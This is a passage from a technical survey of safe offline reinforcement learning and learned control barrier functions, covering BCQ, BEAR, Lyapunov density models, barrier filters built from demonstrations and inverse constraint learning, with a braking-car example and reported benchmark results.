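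Their solution, BCQ, trains a generative model to propose actions like those in the data, adjusts each proposal slightly, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. It behaves like behavior cloning with a single proposal and no adjustment, and approaches ordinary reward maximization over all actions with unlimited proposals and adjustments. In one test, the demonstrator was an expert who acted at random 30 percent of the time and had noise added to the other actions. BCQ did much better than this demonstrator because the data contained both good and bad actions, and BCQ's value estimates let it pick out the good ones.

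Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, argue that BCQ stays too close to the demonstrator's probabilities. Their method, BEAR, aims to exclude actions whose probability under the demonstrator is below a threshold ε and let the agent choose freely among the rest. In their analysis, a low threshold admits actions with unreliable value estimates, while a high one may exclude the best policy. They tested BEAR on data from random and mediocre policies as well as good ones. When a policy acts uniformly at random, every action is equally likely, so a low threshold doesn't exclude any actions, even those that end in failure.

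Later methods give the agent still more freedom inside the support. *PIQL* (Han, Afifi and Marot, 2026) describes several, including SPOT, which estimates the demonstrator's density directly, and DASCO, which trains a network to tell the agent's actions from the demonstrator's. The paper's own method does especially well on navigation tasks that require joining pieces of different runs, as our agent did at (7, 3).

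Gao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that many constraints still pull the agent toward the demonstrator's most common actions. They illustrate this with a grid in which the agent can move only right or down, and an episode ends without reward if it strays from a zigzag path. The demonstrator becomes less likely to make the correct move as it gets closer to the goal. SPOT did well while the correct move was common but failed once the wrong move became more common. Gao and colleagues' method applies the same penalty to every action outside the support and none to those inside. On one standard benchmark, a simulated hopping robot with mediocre data, it scored 100.9, compared with 86.0 for SPOT.

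That freedom is useful for safety only if the reward favors safe actions. In the grid, straying from the path brings no reward, so an agent that maximizes reward also avoids failure. If straying brought more reward than reaching the goal, the same method would let the agent stray every time, because straying is also among the recorded actions. Fujimoto and colleagues' theorem about exact values holds for every reward function, including one that rewards crashing.

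Recent work on safe offline learning treats closeness and safety as separate requirements. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) starts from data with both safe and unsafe runs. Its formulation limits the KL divergence from the demonstrator everywhere. It also requires that no future violation occurs in states that can still be kept safe, and minimizes the violation in the others. In training, the method estimates from the data which states are which and skips any transition in which the state appears safe but the recorded action does not, a step that would be unnecessary if closeness were enough.

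### Assuming a safe demonstrator

In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) explicitly assume that the demonstrator's runs stay in a designated safe set. They point out that BCQ, BEAR and similar methods neither assume that the data exclude unsafe states nor guarantee that the learned policy avoids them. The demonstrator needn't be good at the task, but it has to vary its actions enough for the agent to learn a better policy.

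The agent then maximizes reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from the demonstrator. When the actions are discrete, the best policy has the form

π(a|s) ∝ π_b(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/λ),

where π_b is the demonstrator's policy, Q(s, a) is the estimated long-term value of an action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An action that the demonstrator never takes would keep probability zero, however valuable it looked. If the demonstrator meets the strong condition, the agent is safe by the earlier argument.

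In practice, Lim and colleagues' formula uses a smoothed demonstrator, which mixes a small share of uniformly random actions into π_b so that the KL divergence is always defined. They note that this doesn't affect safety during data collection, which uses the unsmoothed demonstrator. But the smoothing carries over to the learned policy. Every action starts with a positive probability, which the value term can shrink but never reduce to zero, so an agent that samples from this policy is no longer limited to recorded actions.

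The assumption about the demonstrator is also hard to satisfy. Lim and colleagues call it "primarily conceptual" and offer two ways to approximate it. One is to write a rule or controller by hand, which is feasible in simple environments. The other is to fit a policy to a log of safe runs by maximizing the likelihood of the recorded actions. They concede that a policy fitted this way is not strictly guaranteed to act safely, because it may give positive probability to behavior outside the safe data. They therefore use it only to constrain the agent's learning, never to collect data.

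For example, suppose the car's log records braking at 4 and at 5 m/s² in some state, and we fit a normal distribution to these actions. Both recorded actions were safe, but the fitted distribution has positive density at every level of braking, including none, so its support excludes no action.

Lim and colleagues tested the method on FrozenLake, a 16-square grid with holes to avoid, and CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole. On FrozenLake, the method learned faster and more consistently than ordinary Q-learning from the same safe data. On CartPole, they measured risk by the pole's largest angle, and among agents with the top score, theirs kept the pole closest to upright. But the method performed poorly with continuous actions and a demonstrator fitted to data, which they attribute to errors in the fitted demonstrator. Both tasks are small and well understood, so these results show that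 the idea can work where a safe demonstrator is easy to obtain.

### Why a density threshold is short-sighted

If a fitted model gives every action some density, allowing only actions above a threshold can still lead to a state where no action is allowed. For the delivery robot, turning right at the junction passes the threshold but leads to a yard where no action does. Kang and colleagues prove that no fixed number of steps of lookahead is always enough to avoid such traps, even if the planner knows the dynamics and the density perfectly.

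Their construction places an agent at 0 on a line of whole numbers. An action is a whole number that the agent adds to its position, and its reward is that number, so it would rather go right. For a planner that checks four actions ahead, the data can look like this:

| Position | Recorded actions | Density of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | one step right | 0.1 |
| 0, −1, −2, −3 | one step left | 0.1 |
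| −4 | stay | 0.1 |
| 4 | 100 different actions | 0.001 |

With the threshold at 0.1, the planner at position 0 considers four steps to the right, and all four pass. After it takes the first, its four-step plan extends to position 4, where no action passes, but the only recorded action at position 1 is another step right. The agent has to continue to position 4 or do something unrecorded. If it had gone left, it could have stopped at −4 and kept the density at 0.1 forever.

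Checking five actions would solve this case, but it would fail if the corridor were one step longer. Longer plans also take more computation and accumulate errors in the model. Kang and colleagues report that planners of this kind often look only 10 or 20 steps ahead, about 1/150 of the full length of the task.

### Lyapunov density models

The score that sends the delivery robot left, based on the lowest density still to come, is called a Lyapunov density model. The name comes from control Lyapunov functions, energy-like functions that a controller can always prevent from rising. Let P(s, a) be the density of a state and action in the data. A continuous function G is a Lyapunov density model if it satisfies two conditions for every state s and action a:

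- G(s, a) ≥ −ln P(s, a).
- Some next action a′ has G(f(s, a), a′) ≤ G(s, a).

High values of G mean low density. The condition on −ln P prevents G from making a pair look more familiar than it is. The condition on a′ ensures that the agent always has a next action that does not raise G.

From this, Kang and colleagues prove an invariance theorem. For a chosen density c, let S be the set of pairs with G(s, a) ≤ −ln c. If the agent takes an action from a pair in S, some next action also gives a pair in S, so by induction the agent can stay in S forever. Every pair in S has density at least c, because −ln P ≤ G ≤ −ln c.

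The least restrictive choice of G has an explicit formula,

G(s₀, a₀) = min over a₁, a₂, … of max over t ≥ 0 of −ln P(sₜ, aₜ).

The maximum finds the lowest density along a path, and the minimum selects the path whose lowest density is highest. If this G is continuous, its sets are the largest possible for every c. At position 0 in the corridor, going left gives G = −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. Going right gives −ln 0.001, or about 6.9, because the agent can do no better at position 4 than stay there.

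To compute G, start with −ln P and repeatedly replace G(s, a) by

max( −ln P(s, a), γ · min over a′ of G(f(s, a), a′) ).

With γ = 1, the values converge to the formula above wherever it is finite. In the corridor, the first round of this backup raises the value of stepping right at position 3 to 6.9. The second round raises it at position 2, and the increase reaches position 0 in the fourth. A discount γ below 1 makes learning easier to analyze but brings back some of the short-sightedness. With γ = 0.9, a density of 0.001 ten steps ahead has the same effect as a density of about 0.09 at the current step.

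If we count every pair with density below c as a failure, the pairs with G ≤ −ln c form the viability kernel, which is the set of pairs from which the agent can avoid failure forever. Restricting the agent to these pairs also turns the weak condition into the strong one, because once we have removed the actions that lead to a dead end, every remaining action leaves the agent with another permitted action.

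Whether the agent avoids real harm depends on the data, as with the other kinds of closeness. By the invariance theorem, the agent stays out of the failure set if every pairing of a failed state with an action has density below c.

The size of the region the agent can stay within also depends on the demonstrator. Kang and colleagues show this with a system that spirals outward unless corrected. When the data came from random actions centered on doing nothing, the agent could maintain a high data density only in a tiny region. When the data came from a noisy controller that steadied the system, the agent could stay in most of the high-density region.

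Kang and colleagues tested the idea in 2022 on a one-legged hopping robot, a lunar lander and a simulated patient with diabetes. The data for the hopper and the lander came from noisy experts, and the patient's came from a simple controller that kept blood glucose near a target. Each task had between 1 million and 8.5 million recorded transitions. A planner sampled many actions, discarded those that failed the constraint, and took the one with the best predicted result. The researchers compared a Lyapunov density model with a plain density threshold, a limit on disagreement among several learned dynamics models, and no constraint.

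The unconstrained planner rarely succeeded, and the Lyapunov density model earned the most reward in all three tasks. The threshold mattered a great deal. A permissive threshold let the hopper fall, a moderate one let it hop to its goal, and a strict one left it standing still, which is familiar and safe but doesn't accomplish the task.

Two details make the comparison less decisive. The planner looked only one step ahead in every task, which is when a plain density threshold takes least account of later steps. For the hopper and the lander, Kang and colleagues also manually labeled the points where runs had ended early as low density before training the Lyapunov density model. Some of the model's advantage on those two tasks may come from information about failures that the density alone didn't contain. The glucose task had no such labels, and the Lyapunov density model still did better,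 even though Kang and colleagues trained it with a discount of 0.9.

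## Barrier functions learned from safe demonstrations

A Lyapunov density model scores actions by how familiar they and their consequences are. A control barrier function instead limits how fast the state may approach the edge of a safe set, so the agent can take undemonstrated actions that respect this limit. Engineers usually derive such functions by hand from a model of the system, but an algorithm can also learn them from safe demonstrations. Under strict conditions, the learned function provably keeps the agent within the region the demonstrations cover.

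### The barrier condition

A barrier function h gives each state a number that is zero or more in the safe set and negative outside it. It is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, the agent has at least one action for which

dh/dt ≥ −κh,

where κ is a positive constant. The value of h may fall, but it has to fall more slowly as it nears zero, and at zero it can't fall at all. (Many papers replace κh with some other increasing function of h that is zero when h is.)

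To see why this keeps the state in the safe set, multiply h by e^(κt). The product changes at the rate e^(κt)(dh/dt + κh), which the condition makes zero or more. The product therefore never drops below its starting value h(0), which gives

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−κt).

If h starts at zero or above and the agent meets the condition at every moment, h stays at zero or above and the agent never leaves the safe set. If that set contains no failures, the agent never fails. The proof also requires the agent's action to change without sudden jumps as the state changes, so that the system follows a single well-defined path.

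On the boundary, the condition agrees with Nagumo's theorem. In the interior, it also limits how quickly the agent can approach the boundary, so the agent starts correcting its course before it gets there.

Not every measure of safety is a barrier function. The braking car's distance from the wall, d, is positive until the crash, but it falls at rate v however hard the driver brakes at that instant. At 10 m and 20 m/s, with κ = 1 per second, d may fall at no more than 10 m/s, but it is falling at 20 m/s. The car's margin, h = d − v²/10, is a barrier function. Under braking b it changes at the rate −v(1 − b/5). Full braking makes this rate zero, which satisfies the condition in every state with h ≥ 0.

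### Changing an action as little as possible

A barrier function can serve as a safety filter for any policy. The filter receives the policy's proposed action a₀ and solves

minimize ‖a − a₀‖² subject to ∇h(s) · (f(s) + g(s)a) ≥ −κh(s),

where f(s) + g(s)a is the rate at which the state changes. If the proposed action already meets the condition, the solution is that action. Otherwise, it is the nearest action that does. Because the action enters the constraint linearly, this is a quadratic program, a standard kind of optimization problem. A computer can solve one about 1,000 times a second, according to Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*.

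For the car with κ = 1 per second, the constraint becomes

b ≥ 5(1 − h/v).

At 50 m and 20 m/s, h is 10, so the filter requires braking of at least 2.5 m/s². If the driver proposes braking at 1 m/s², the filter raises it to 2.5 m/s², but it doesn't change a proposed 4 m/s². At 40 m and the same speed, h is zero and the filter requires the full 5 m/s². At 60 m, h is 20 and the driver may coast. A smaller κ makes the filter intervene earlier. With κ = 0.5, the car at 50 m has to brake at 3.75 m/s² or more.

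The proof assumes the filter acts continuously. Suppose it recalculates only every two seconds and holds the braking at 2.5 m/s² in between. The car that started at 50 m is then 15 m from the wall at 15 m/s, and it needs 22.5 m to stop. If the filter recalculates after one second, the car can still stop about 0.6 m short of the wall. A discrete-time version of the condition avoids this problem by limiting how much h can fall over a whole step, h(s′) ≥ (1 − κ)h(s), with κ between 0 and 1. Both versions assume deterministic dynamics, since a random gust could push h below zero despite the filter.

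### A proof from demonstrations

The car's barrier function has a simple formula, but for most systems nobody knows one. *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020) shows how to learn h from recorded safe behavior and prove that the result is valid. The method assumes that the dynamics are known and that the designer can specify which states count as failures, such as two aircraft being too close together. Experts supply a list of states with a safe action for each.

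The method draws a ball of radius ε around every recorded state. The union of these balls is the demonstrated region, which must not contain any failures. The designer then surrounds the region with a thin layer, samples points throughout the layer and labels them all unsafe. This step doesn't require an expert because the sampled points don't need actions. Many of them may be safe, but labeling them unsafe forces the learned safe set to stay inside the demonstrated region.

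Next, an optimizer looks for a smooth function h that satisfies inequalities at the recorded states and the layer points. To extend these to all the states in between, the proof uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a function can change per unit of distance. Let L_h be the constant for h. Let q be the amount by which an action satisfies the barrier condition,

q(s, a) = ∇h(s) · (f(s) + g(s)a) + κh(s),

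and let L_q be the constant for q when the action is held fixed. If η is the largest distance from any state in the layer to the nearest sampled point, the requirements are as follows.

| Where | Inequality at the sampled points | Spacing needed | What follows in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrounding layer | h ≤ −γ_unsafe | η < γ_unsafe / L_h | h < 0 |
| Inner recorded states | h ≥ γ_safe | ε ≤ γ_safe / L_h | h ≥ 0 |
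| All recorded states | q ≥ γ_dyn for the expert's action | ε ≤ γ_dyn / L_q | q ≥ 0 for that action |

The three γ values are positive margins that the designer chooses. The reasoning is the same in each row. Every state in the demonstrated region is within ε of a state an expert visited, where the expert's action satisfied the barrier condition by a margin of at least γ_dyn. Between the two states, q can fall by at most L_q ε, which is no more than γ_dyn, so the same action still satisfies the condition.

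By the theorem, if h meets all these requirements, the states with h ≥ 0 form a nonempty set inside the demonstrated region, and h is a valid control barrier function there. The filter then keeps the agent in that set, by the argument in the previous subsection. The filter may choose different actions from the experts', which are used only to prove that a suitable action exists in every state.

The second row applies only to inner recorded states because h needs room to fall from γ_safe to −γ_unsafe. Since the slope of h is at most L_h, this takes a distance of at least (γ_safe + γ_unsafe)/L_h, so Robey and colleagues drop the requirement for recorded states closer than that to the layer points. Larger margins allow wider spacing between data points, but they also shrink the certified set or require a steeper function.

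Robey and colleagues checked the conditions on a system with two quantities. The experts circled the origin at several radii, and further recordings moved in toward the middle of this ring from either side. The recorded states had a spacing of ε ≈ 0.017, with γ_dyn = 0.01, so the theorem required L_q to be at most about 0.6. The learned function passed. (They took the slope at each sampled point as the Lipschitz constant around it, which is slightly less than a full proof requires, because the function could be steeper between points.)

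The certified set was a ring with inner and outer radii of about 0.23 and 0.4, roughly half the area of the demonstrated region. It excluded the center, even though there was no danger there. Robey and colleagues propose an extension that accepts such an enclosed region without covering it, if every path from there to a failure must first cross the certified set. In their simulations, the filter also returned the system to the ring from starting points well outside the demonstrated region, though the theorem doesn't apply to those points.

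### What the experts have to demonstrate

The certified set depends on what the experts did, even if the system could do more. Suppose a car's log contains no braking above 2 m/s². The proof can use only recorded actions, so it can certify only states with d ≥ v²/4, where braking at 2 m/s² is enough to stop in time.

Even demonstrations of full braking can't certify the whole viability kernel. At a recorded state with h = 0, the third inequality requires the expert's action to raise h by at least γ_dyn per second, but full braking only keeps the car's margin, d − v²/10, constant. The designer would need a more cautious function, such as d − v²/8, which full braking raises while the car is moving. Robey and colleagues therefore advise experts to demonstrate how to move away from the unsafe set.

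The recorded states must also surround one another. The function h is zero or more throughout the ball of radius ε around an inner recorded state and negative everywhere in the layer, so the ball can't touch the layer. Other balls must therefore cover that ball's surface. The two recorded runs of the braking car trace thin curves through the plane of distances and speeds. Neither curve has an interior, so the runs would certify nothing even if the log had an entry every millisecond. The experts would have to drive at many speeds from each distance.

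This makes the number of points grow exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. Robey and colleagues put it on the order of (r/ε)^n for a region of diameter r with n quantities. For a box with sides of length 1 and a spacing of 0.1, that means:

| Quantities in the state | Points needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100 |
| 4 | 10,000 |
| 6 | 1 million |
| 10 | 10 billion |

Halving the spacing in ten dimensions multiplies the last figure by 1,024. Robey and colleagues point out that experts visit only a small part of the state space, which reduces r. This helps a lot in practice, but it doesn't change the exponent, because the data must still fill that region in every dimension.

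A larger test used two simulated aircraft described by six quantities in total. The researchers trained a neural network with a penalty whenever it violated an inequality, and they judged the result by simulation. One set of demonstrations came from a controller with a hand-derived barrier function, and another from people steering both aircraft in a browser game. Without a filter, the aircraft would have collided from every starting position tested, but the functions learned from each set kept them apart. The hand-derived function let the aircraft pass closer to each other than the learned functions did. These results suggest that far less data than the theorem requires can produce a useful filter, but without the theorem's guarantee.

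### Unlikely actions in place of unsafe states

Sampling a layer around the data is impractical when the state is a camera image. Castañeda and colleagues instead generate unsafe examples from the demonstrations. They train an imitator that gives a probability density for each action. At each recorded state, they sample random actions and keep those whose density falls below a threshold. They then use a learned dynamics model to predict the state one step after each of these actions, and treat the predicted states as unsafe during training.

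The method compresses the images into a short list of numbers and learns the dynamics and the barrier function on that list. The loss function penalizes values of h that are too low at demonstrated states, values that are too high at states presumed unsafe, and violations of the barrier condition by demonstrated actions. Castañeda and colleagues call the result an in-distribution barrier function because it is meant to keep the system in familiar states. The method needs no examples of failure, but it assumes that the demonstrations contain no unviable states.

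They tested their filter in two simulations with policies that ignored safety. One policy drove a robot straight toward a goal in a room with an obstacle, and the other drove a car forward in a corridor with right-angle turns. The table compares their filter with one that allows only actions above a density threshold, at the strictest of the three thresholds tested. Collision rates are shares of time, and the robot's include time outside the room's limits.

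| Task | No filter | Density threshold | In-distribution barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a room | 46.72% | 2.48% | 0.28% |
| Car in a corridor | 81.00% | 8.78% | 1.56% |

The barrier filter also changed the policy's actions much less than the density filter did. The total squared change was 109 with the barrier filter and 189 with the density filter for the robot, and 278 and 751 for the car. The density filter had the true state, while the barrier filter had only images. However, when none of 200 sampled actions met the density threshold, the density filter used the original action, and a better fallback might have narrowed the gap.

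Castañeda and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee a control-invariant set. Training encourages the learned function to satisfy the barrier conditions at a finite number of points, but nothing limits how badly it may violate them between those points. Robey and colleagues use Lipschitz constants and dense sampling to prove that the conditions also hold between samples, but neither is available for Castañeda and colleagues' method.

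The unsafe labels are also unreliable, because an unlikely action is often harmless. At 40 m and 10 m/s, the gentle driver of our car brakes at 2 m/s². Full braking is unlikely there, so the method would label the resulting state, 32.5 m and 5 m/s, as unsafe. But that state has a margin of 30 m, which is more than the 24.6 m left by the driver's own action.

Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, found that states one step away from the demonstrations often lie among the experts' own states when demonstrations are dense and the state has few dimensions. Training then labels the same area both safe and unsafe. To avoid this, they assume that the designer knows the dynamics and has a controller that pursues the task without regard for safety. If this controller would enter a state that the experts avoid,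 their method treats the state as unsafe. It simulates the controller with a filter, trains a classifier to distinguish the simulated states from the experts' states, updates the filter and repeats. The final classifier labels the data for training the barrier function.

Yang and Sibai compared their method with in-distribution barrier functions and with ROCBF, a follow-up to Robey and colleagues' method that treats the outermost recorded states as unsafe. On a simulated quadrotor with six state variables, 65.7 percent of runs ended in collision with the in-distribution function, 75 percent with ROCBF and 17.1 percent with their method. A slower version of their method reduced this to 9.3 percent. When the same kind of network was trained with correct safety labels, only 1.5 percent of runs ended in collision, so most of the remaining failures seem to come from errors in the labels.

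The result for ROCBF doesn't contradict Robey and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the demonstrations densely cover the relevant states. The 60 demonstrations had at most 300 steps each, giving at most 18,000 recorded states, while covering a six-dimensional box at a spacing of one-tenth its width would take a million states. Yang and Sibai's method has no proof of correctness either. They cite a theorem that, given suitably varied demonstrations, an ideal version of the inference step recovers exactly the states from which failure is inevitable. The trained classifier only approximates that ideal step, and the barrier conditions are again penalties in a loss function.

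### Filters that leave their own training data

A filter that relies on a function learned from a fixed log can steer the system to a state the log doesn't cover, where its next correction may be wrong. Tabbara and Sibai (2025) point out in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* that coverage-based proofs avoid this problem by assuming that the data cover every state the system will reach.

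When the barrier filter changes an action to avoid an obstacle, it can also move the robot into a state that the policy's demonstrations don't contain, where the policy may choose poor actions. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes this problem for robot policies that take images and written instructions, and proposes collecting more diverse demonstrations in advance. A valid barrier function would still keep the robot safe, because the filter's proof doesn't depend on the policy, but the robot might no longer complete its task.

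Tabbara and Sibai instead train the filter to avoid unfamiliar states. They sample random actions at safe recorded states, predict the next state for each, and penalize high values of h there. Unlike Castañeda and colleagues, they don't label all these predicted states unsafe, and they use recorded failures as well as safe runs. Every barrier condition in their method, including the penalty on high values, is a term in the loss, so training pushes h toward meeting the conditions but doesn't prove that it meets any of them.

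In *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025) are similarly cautious about labeling. They mark an unlabeled recorded state as safe only if a learned policy can find an action that leads to a familiar state with a positive h. This resembles a round of the recursion for the viability kernel, with the learned h determining which states remain in the set, so an error in h can spread to the new labels. Yu and colleagues say they aim to outperform existing methods without providing a complete guarantee.

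*V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) builds the recursion into the barrier function itself. The target for h at a recorded state is the smaller of h at the next recorded state and a given measure of how far the current state is from failure. Where similar states have several recorded outcomes, training gives more weight to the safer ones. This lets the function reflect the best recorded actions without evaluating any unrecorded ones. The filter then uses a learned model of the dynamics to correct the policy's actions.

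Tayal and colleagues prove that the ideal recursion keeps a safe state safe for the next step if the barrier function and its derivatives are exact, but they say the trained function is not a formally verified certificate. In 500 test episodes with a simulated ground vehicle, a behavior-cloned policy stayed safe 48.9 percent of the time. Adding a filter raised the safety rate to 92.5 percent with a version of Robey and colleagues' function, 92.9 percent with the in-distribution function, 93.6 percent with Tabbara and Sibai's, and 98.3 percent with Tayal and colleagues' own. Their filter reached 99.5 percent when given the true dynamics, so errors in the learned dynamics may account for much of the remaining risk.

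The older methods did far better here than in Yang and Sibai's quadrotor test. Without a proof, good results on one system are weak evidence of how often the same method will fail on another.

### Discriminative barrier functions

Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, learn a barrier function while the agent practices. The work, from July 2026, builds on adversarial imitation learning. In that method, a network called a discriminator learns to tell the agent's behavior from the expert's, and the agent earns reward for behavior that the discriminator can't tell apart. Here the discriminator scores each transition by

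h(s′) − h(s) + κh(s),

which is zero or more exactly when the transition satisfies the discrete-time barrier condition. Training raises the score for the expert's transitions and lowers it for the agent's. It also pushes h above zero at the expert's states and below zero at the agent's. The log needs no actions, and for the hardware test it contained only positions.

The method assumes that everything the expert does is safe and everything the agent does is unsafe. The second assumption becomes less accurate as the agent learns to imitate the expert. An agent that imitates the expert perfectly visits the same states, so those states are labeled both safe and unsafe. Vishwakarma and colleagues acknowledge that the barrier function may reject safe behavior when the demonstrations show only a few of the ways to do a task.

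Their proof shows that, under idealized assumptions, the method's training objective is that of adversarial imitation with discriminators restricted to those built from barrier functions. The neural networks they use may not meet those assumptions. Training encourages h to satisfy the barrier condition in every safe state and the agent to stay in the safe set, but the proof doesn't guarantee either, even under those assumptions.

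The hardware test used recordings of an expert driving a small race car in a room without obstacles. The agents were trained in simulation with randomly placed obstacles, then run in the real room with four obstacle layouts. Each agent had 20 trials.

| Agent | Collisions | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Policy without barrier training | 10 | 0 |
| Policy with barrier training | 0 | 1 |
| Planner without barrier training | 6 | 0 |
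| Planner with barrier training | 0 | 13 |

The planner's result is the most useful because the planner avoided collisions and usually completed the task. The policy with barrier training also had no collisions, but it reached the goal only once. Zero collisions in 20 trials is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The barrier function's input also included whether an obstacle occupied the robot's current position, which made obstacles easier to recognize. In a separate simulated test, one of the three standard imitation methods had no collisions even without barrier training, while the other two collided in 12.3 and 20.5 percent of runs.

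### Proving the condition after or during training

*Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) points out that training a network to satisfy inequalities at sampled states does not by itself make it a certificate. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) checks the function after training, at a dense set of points, and uses Lipschitz constants to extend the result to the states in between, with a stated level of confidence. The number of points still grows exponentially with the dimension. The paper also suggests estimating the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics from sampled pairs of states. The steepest slope in a sample is only a lower bound on the true constant, but the proof needs an upper bound, so an underestimate could lead to certifying an invalid function.

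*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) computes a barrier function and a safe set from recorded one-step transitions, without a model of the dynamics. It assumes a known Lipschitz constant for the dynamics, which limits how much the next state can differ when the current state and action change slightly. The guarantee is deterministic, but it fails if the assumed constant is too low. The data can include several actions tried from the same state, which a demonstrator's log rarely contains.

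*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) presents a loss function that covers whole sets of states at once, leaving no gaps between sampled points. If the loss reaches zero, this formally proves that the learned function separates every reachable state from every unsafe one. The paper reports that the method scales well with the dimension of the system. The method is probably the most promising way around the covering requirement, but it learns from a description of the system and its unsafe states, and the proof doesn't use demonstrations.

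Another approach uses a fixed backup policy, such as full braking for the car. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* describes backup barrier functions, for which a state counts as safe if the backup policy would keep the system safe from there. The filter checks this by simulating the backup policy while the system runs. The resulting safe set is usually smaller than the viability kernel, but the designer doesn't need to cover it with data in advance. A demonstrator's recorded emergency maneuver could serve as the backup policy if the dynamics model is accurate enough to predict where it leads.

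## What near-misses and failures add

The two recorded runs of the braking car end 15 m and 20 m from the wall. If the wall had been 14 m closer, both runs would still have been safe, and the log would show the same driving. An agent can learn careful driving from such a log, but not how much room the driver had to spare.

### What safe demonstrations leave open

Inverse constraint learning, which Yang and Sibai use to label unsafe states, infers a forbidden region from behavior that would have earned more reward but that the expert avoided. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that this region includes both failures and the states from which failure is inevitable. Given a log of drives through a forest, the method would find the trees and every state from which hitting a tree is inevitable.

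Their lemma is that two experts who maximize the same measure of performance have exactly the same best policies, even if one only has to stay out of the failure set and the other has to stay out of the whole backward reachable tube. Any policy that enters the tube eventually enters the failure set, so a policy that avoids the failure set also avoids the tube. The failure set is part of the tube, so a policy that avoids the tube also avoids the failure set. The experts therefore choose from the same policies. For example, a driver told not to touch the wall and a driver told to keep d ≥ v²/10 will drive identically, so it is impossible to tell from any amount of their data which instruction each had.

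(The proof treats failure as certain from every state in the tube. But Qadri and colleagues define the tube for the worst possible disturbance, so a driver who is lucky with the road surface could pass through part of it unharmed.)

A theorem then shows how learning can recover the tube. It assumes that the expert maximizes reward plus entropy, a measure of how random the actions are. Such an expert keeps some probability on everything the constraint allows. The learner first maximizes the same objective with no constraint, so it visits every state. Let ρ₀(s) be how often the learner visits state s, and ρ_E(s) how often the expert does. The classifier that best separates the two gives each state the score

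c(s) = ln( ρ₀(s) / ρ_E(s) ).

The score is infinite at exactly the states the expert never visits. These are the states in the tube, because the expert visits every state outside the tube and never enters it.

Real experts don't visit every safe state. If we applied the same classifier to the car's two runs, it would give infinite scores to almost all states, including safe ones such as moving slowly 50 m from the wall. Qadri and colleagues point out that combining demonstrations of many tasks covers more of the safe states.

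Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated vehicle steering around a round obstacle, with about 200 demonstrations between different starting points and goals. When the vehicle could turn and change speed quickly, the tube and the learned constraint were barely larger than the obstacle. When the vehicle was sluggish, both were larger. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to areas with few demonstrations.

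Because the tube depends on the dynamics, a constraint learned from one car may not suit a car with different brakes. Our driver's car brakes at 5 m/s², so the learned constraint requires 40 m at 20 m/s. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² needs only 25 m, so the constraint keeps it 15 m farther back than necessary. A car limited to 4 m/s² needs 50 m. Qadri and colleagues analyze an agent that plans whole trajectories within the learned constraint using its own dynamics. They find that it may be too cautious or have no permitted plan, but they don't find that it crashes. The car with weak brakes would have to start slowing down at least 50 m from the wall, because otherwise it would break the constraint later. But a filter that checks only the current state would accept 45 m at 20 m/s, and the car would hit the wall at about 6 m/s.

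### The trouble with copying a near-miss

Suppose a driver going 20 m/s brakes fully 41 m from the wall and stops 1 m short of it. This near-miss shows that the state is viable, which neither of the original runs could show. It also supplies the right action for a state that an agent might reach by mistake. Without it, an imitator at 41 m and 20 m/s might fall back on the entry "40 m, 10 m/s, brake at 2" and hit the wall at about 15 m/s.

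But an imitator that copies the whole run also copies its 1 m margin. If it reacts 0.1 s late, it starts braking at 39 m and hits the wall at about 3 m/s. If it brakes from 60 m at the same speed, it can react up to 1 s late and still stop in time. In general, a driver who brakes fully after the delay can be up to m/v seconds late, where m is the margin in metres and v is the speed in metres per second.

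An imitator therefore has no reason to repeat the approach, which used up almost all of the margin. But the recovery preserved what was left, and it is the best thing to do for any agent that reaches 41 m.

### Pushing the demonstrator toward danger

Asking drivers to produce more near-misses would also add more reckless approaches to the log. *SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by having a computer push the system toward danger. While an expert controls the system, the method adds a disturbance to each action. It uses precomputed Hamilton-Jacobi values to choose the disturbance that steers the system most directly toward failure. The system carries out the disturbed action, but the log stores the action the expert chose. If a driver brakes at 5 m/s² and the disturbance removes 2 m/s², the car slows at 3 m/s² and the log records 5 m/s².

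The disturbance simulates errors that the imitator might make later. Its maximum size varies randomly from step to step, so the expert has to recover from both small and large disturbances. The imitator then learns by ordinary behavior cloning.

In a simulated room with obstacles, stronger disturbances made the trained robot safer. With disturbances of up to 20 percent of its maximum turning rate, the robot collided in 19 percent of test runs. Collisions fell to 11 percent of runs when the limit was 40 percent, and to 7 percent when it was 60 percent. The safe runs scored about 6 percent worse by the expert's own measure. In a second simulation, an aircraft using camera images to taxi along a runway left it in 66 percent of runs with the weakest disturbance and 11 percent with the strongest.

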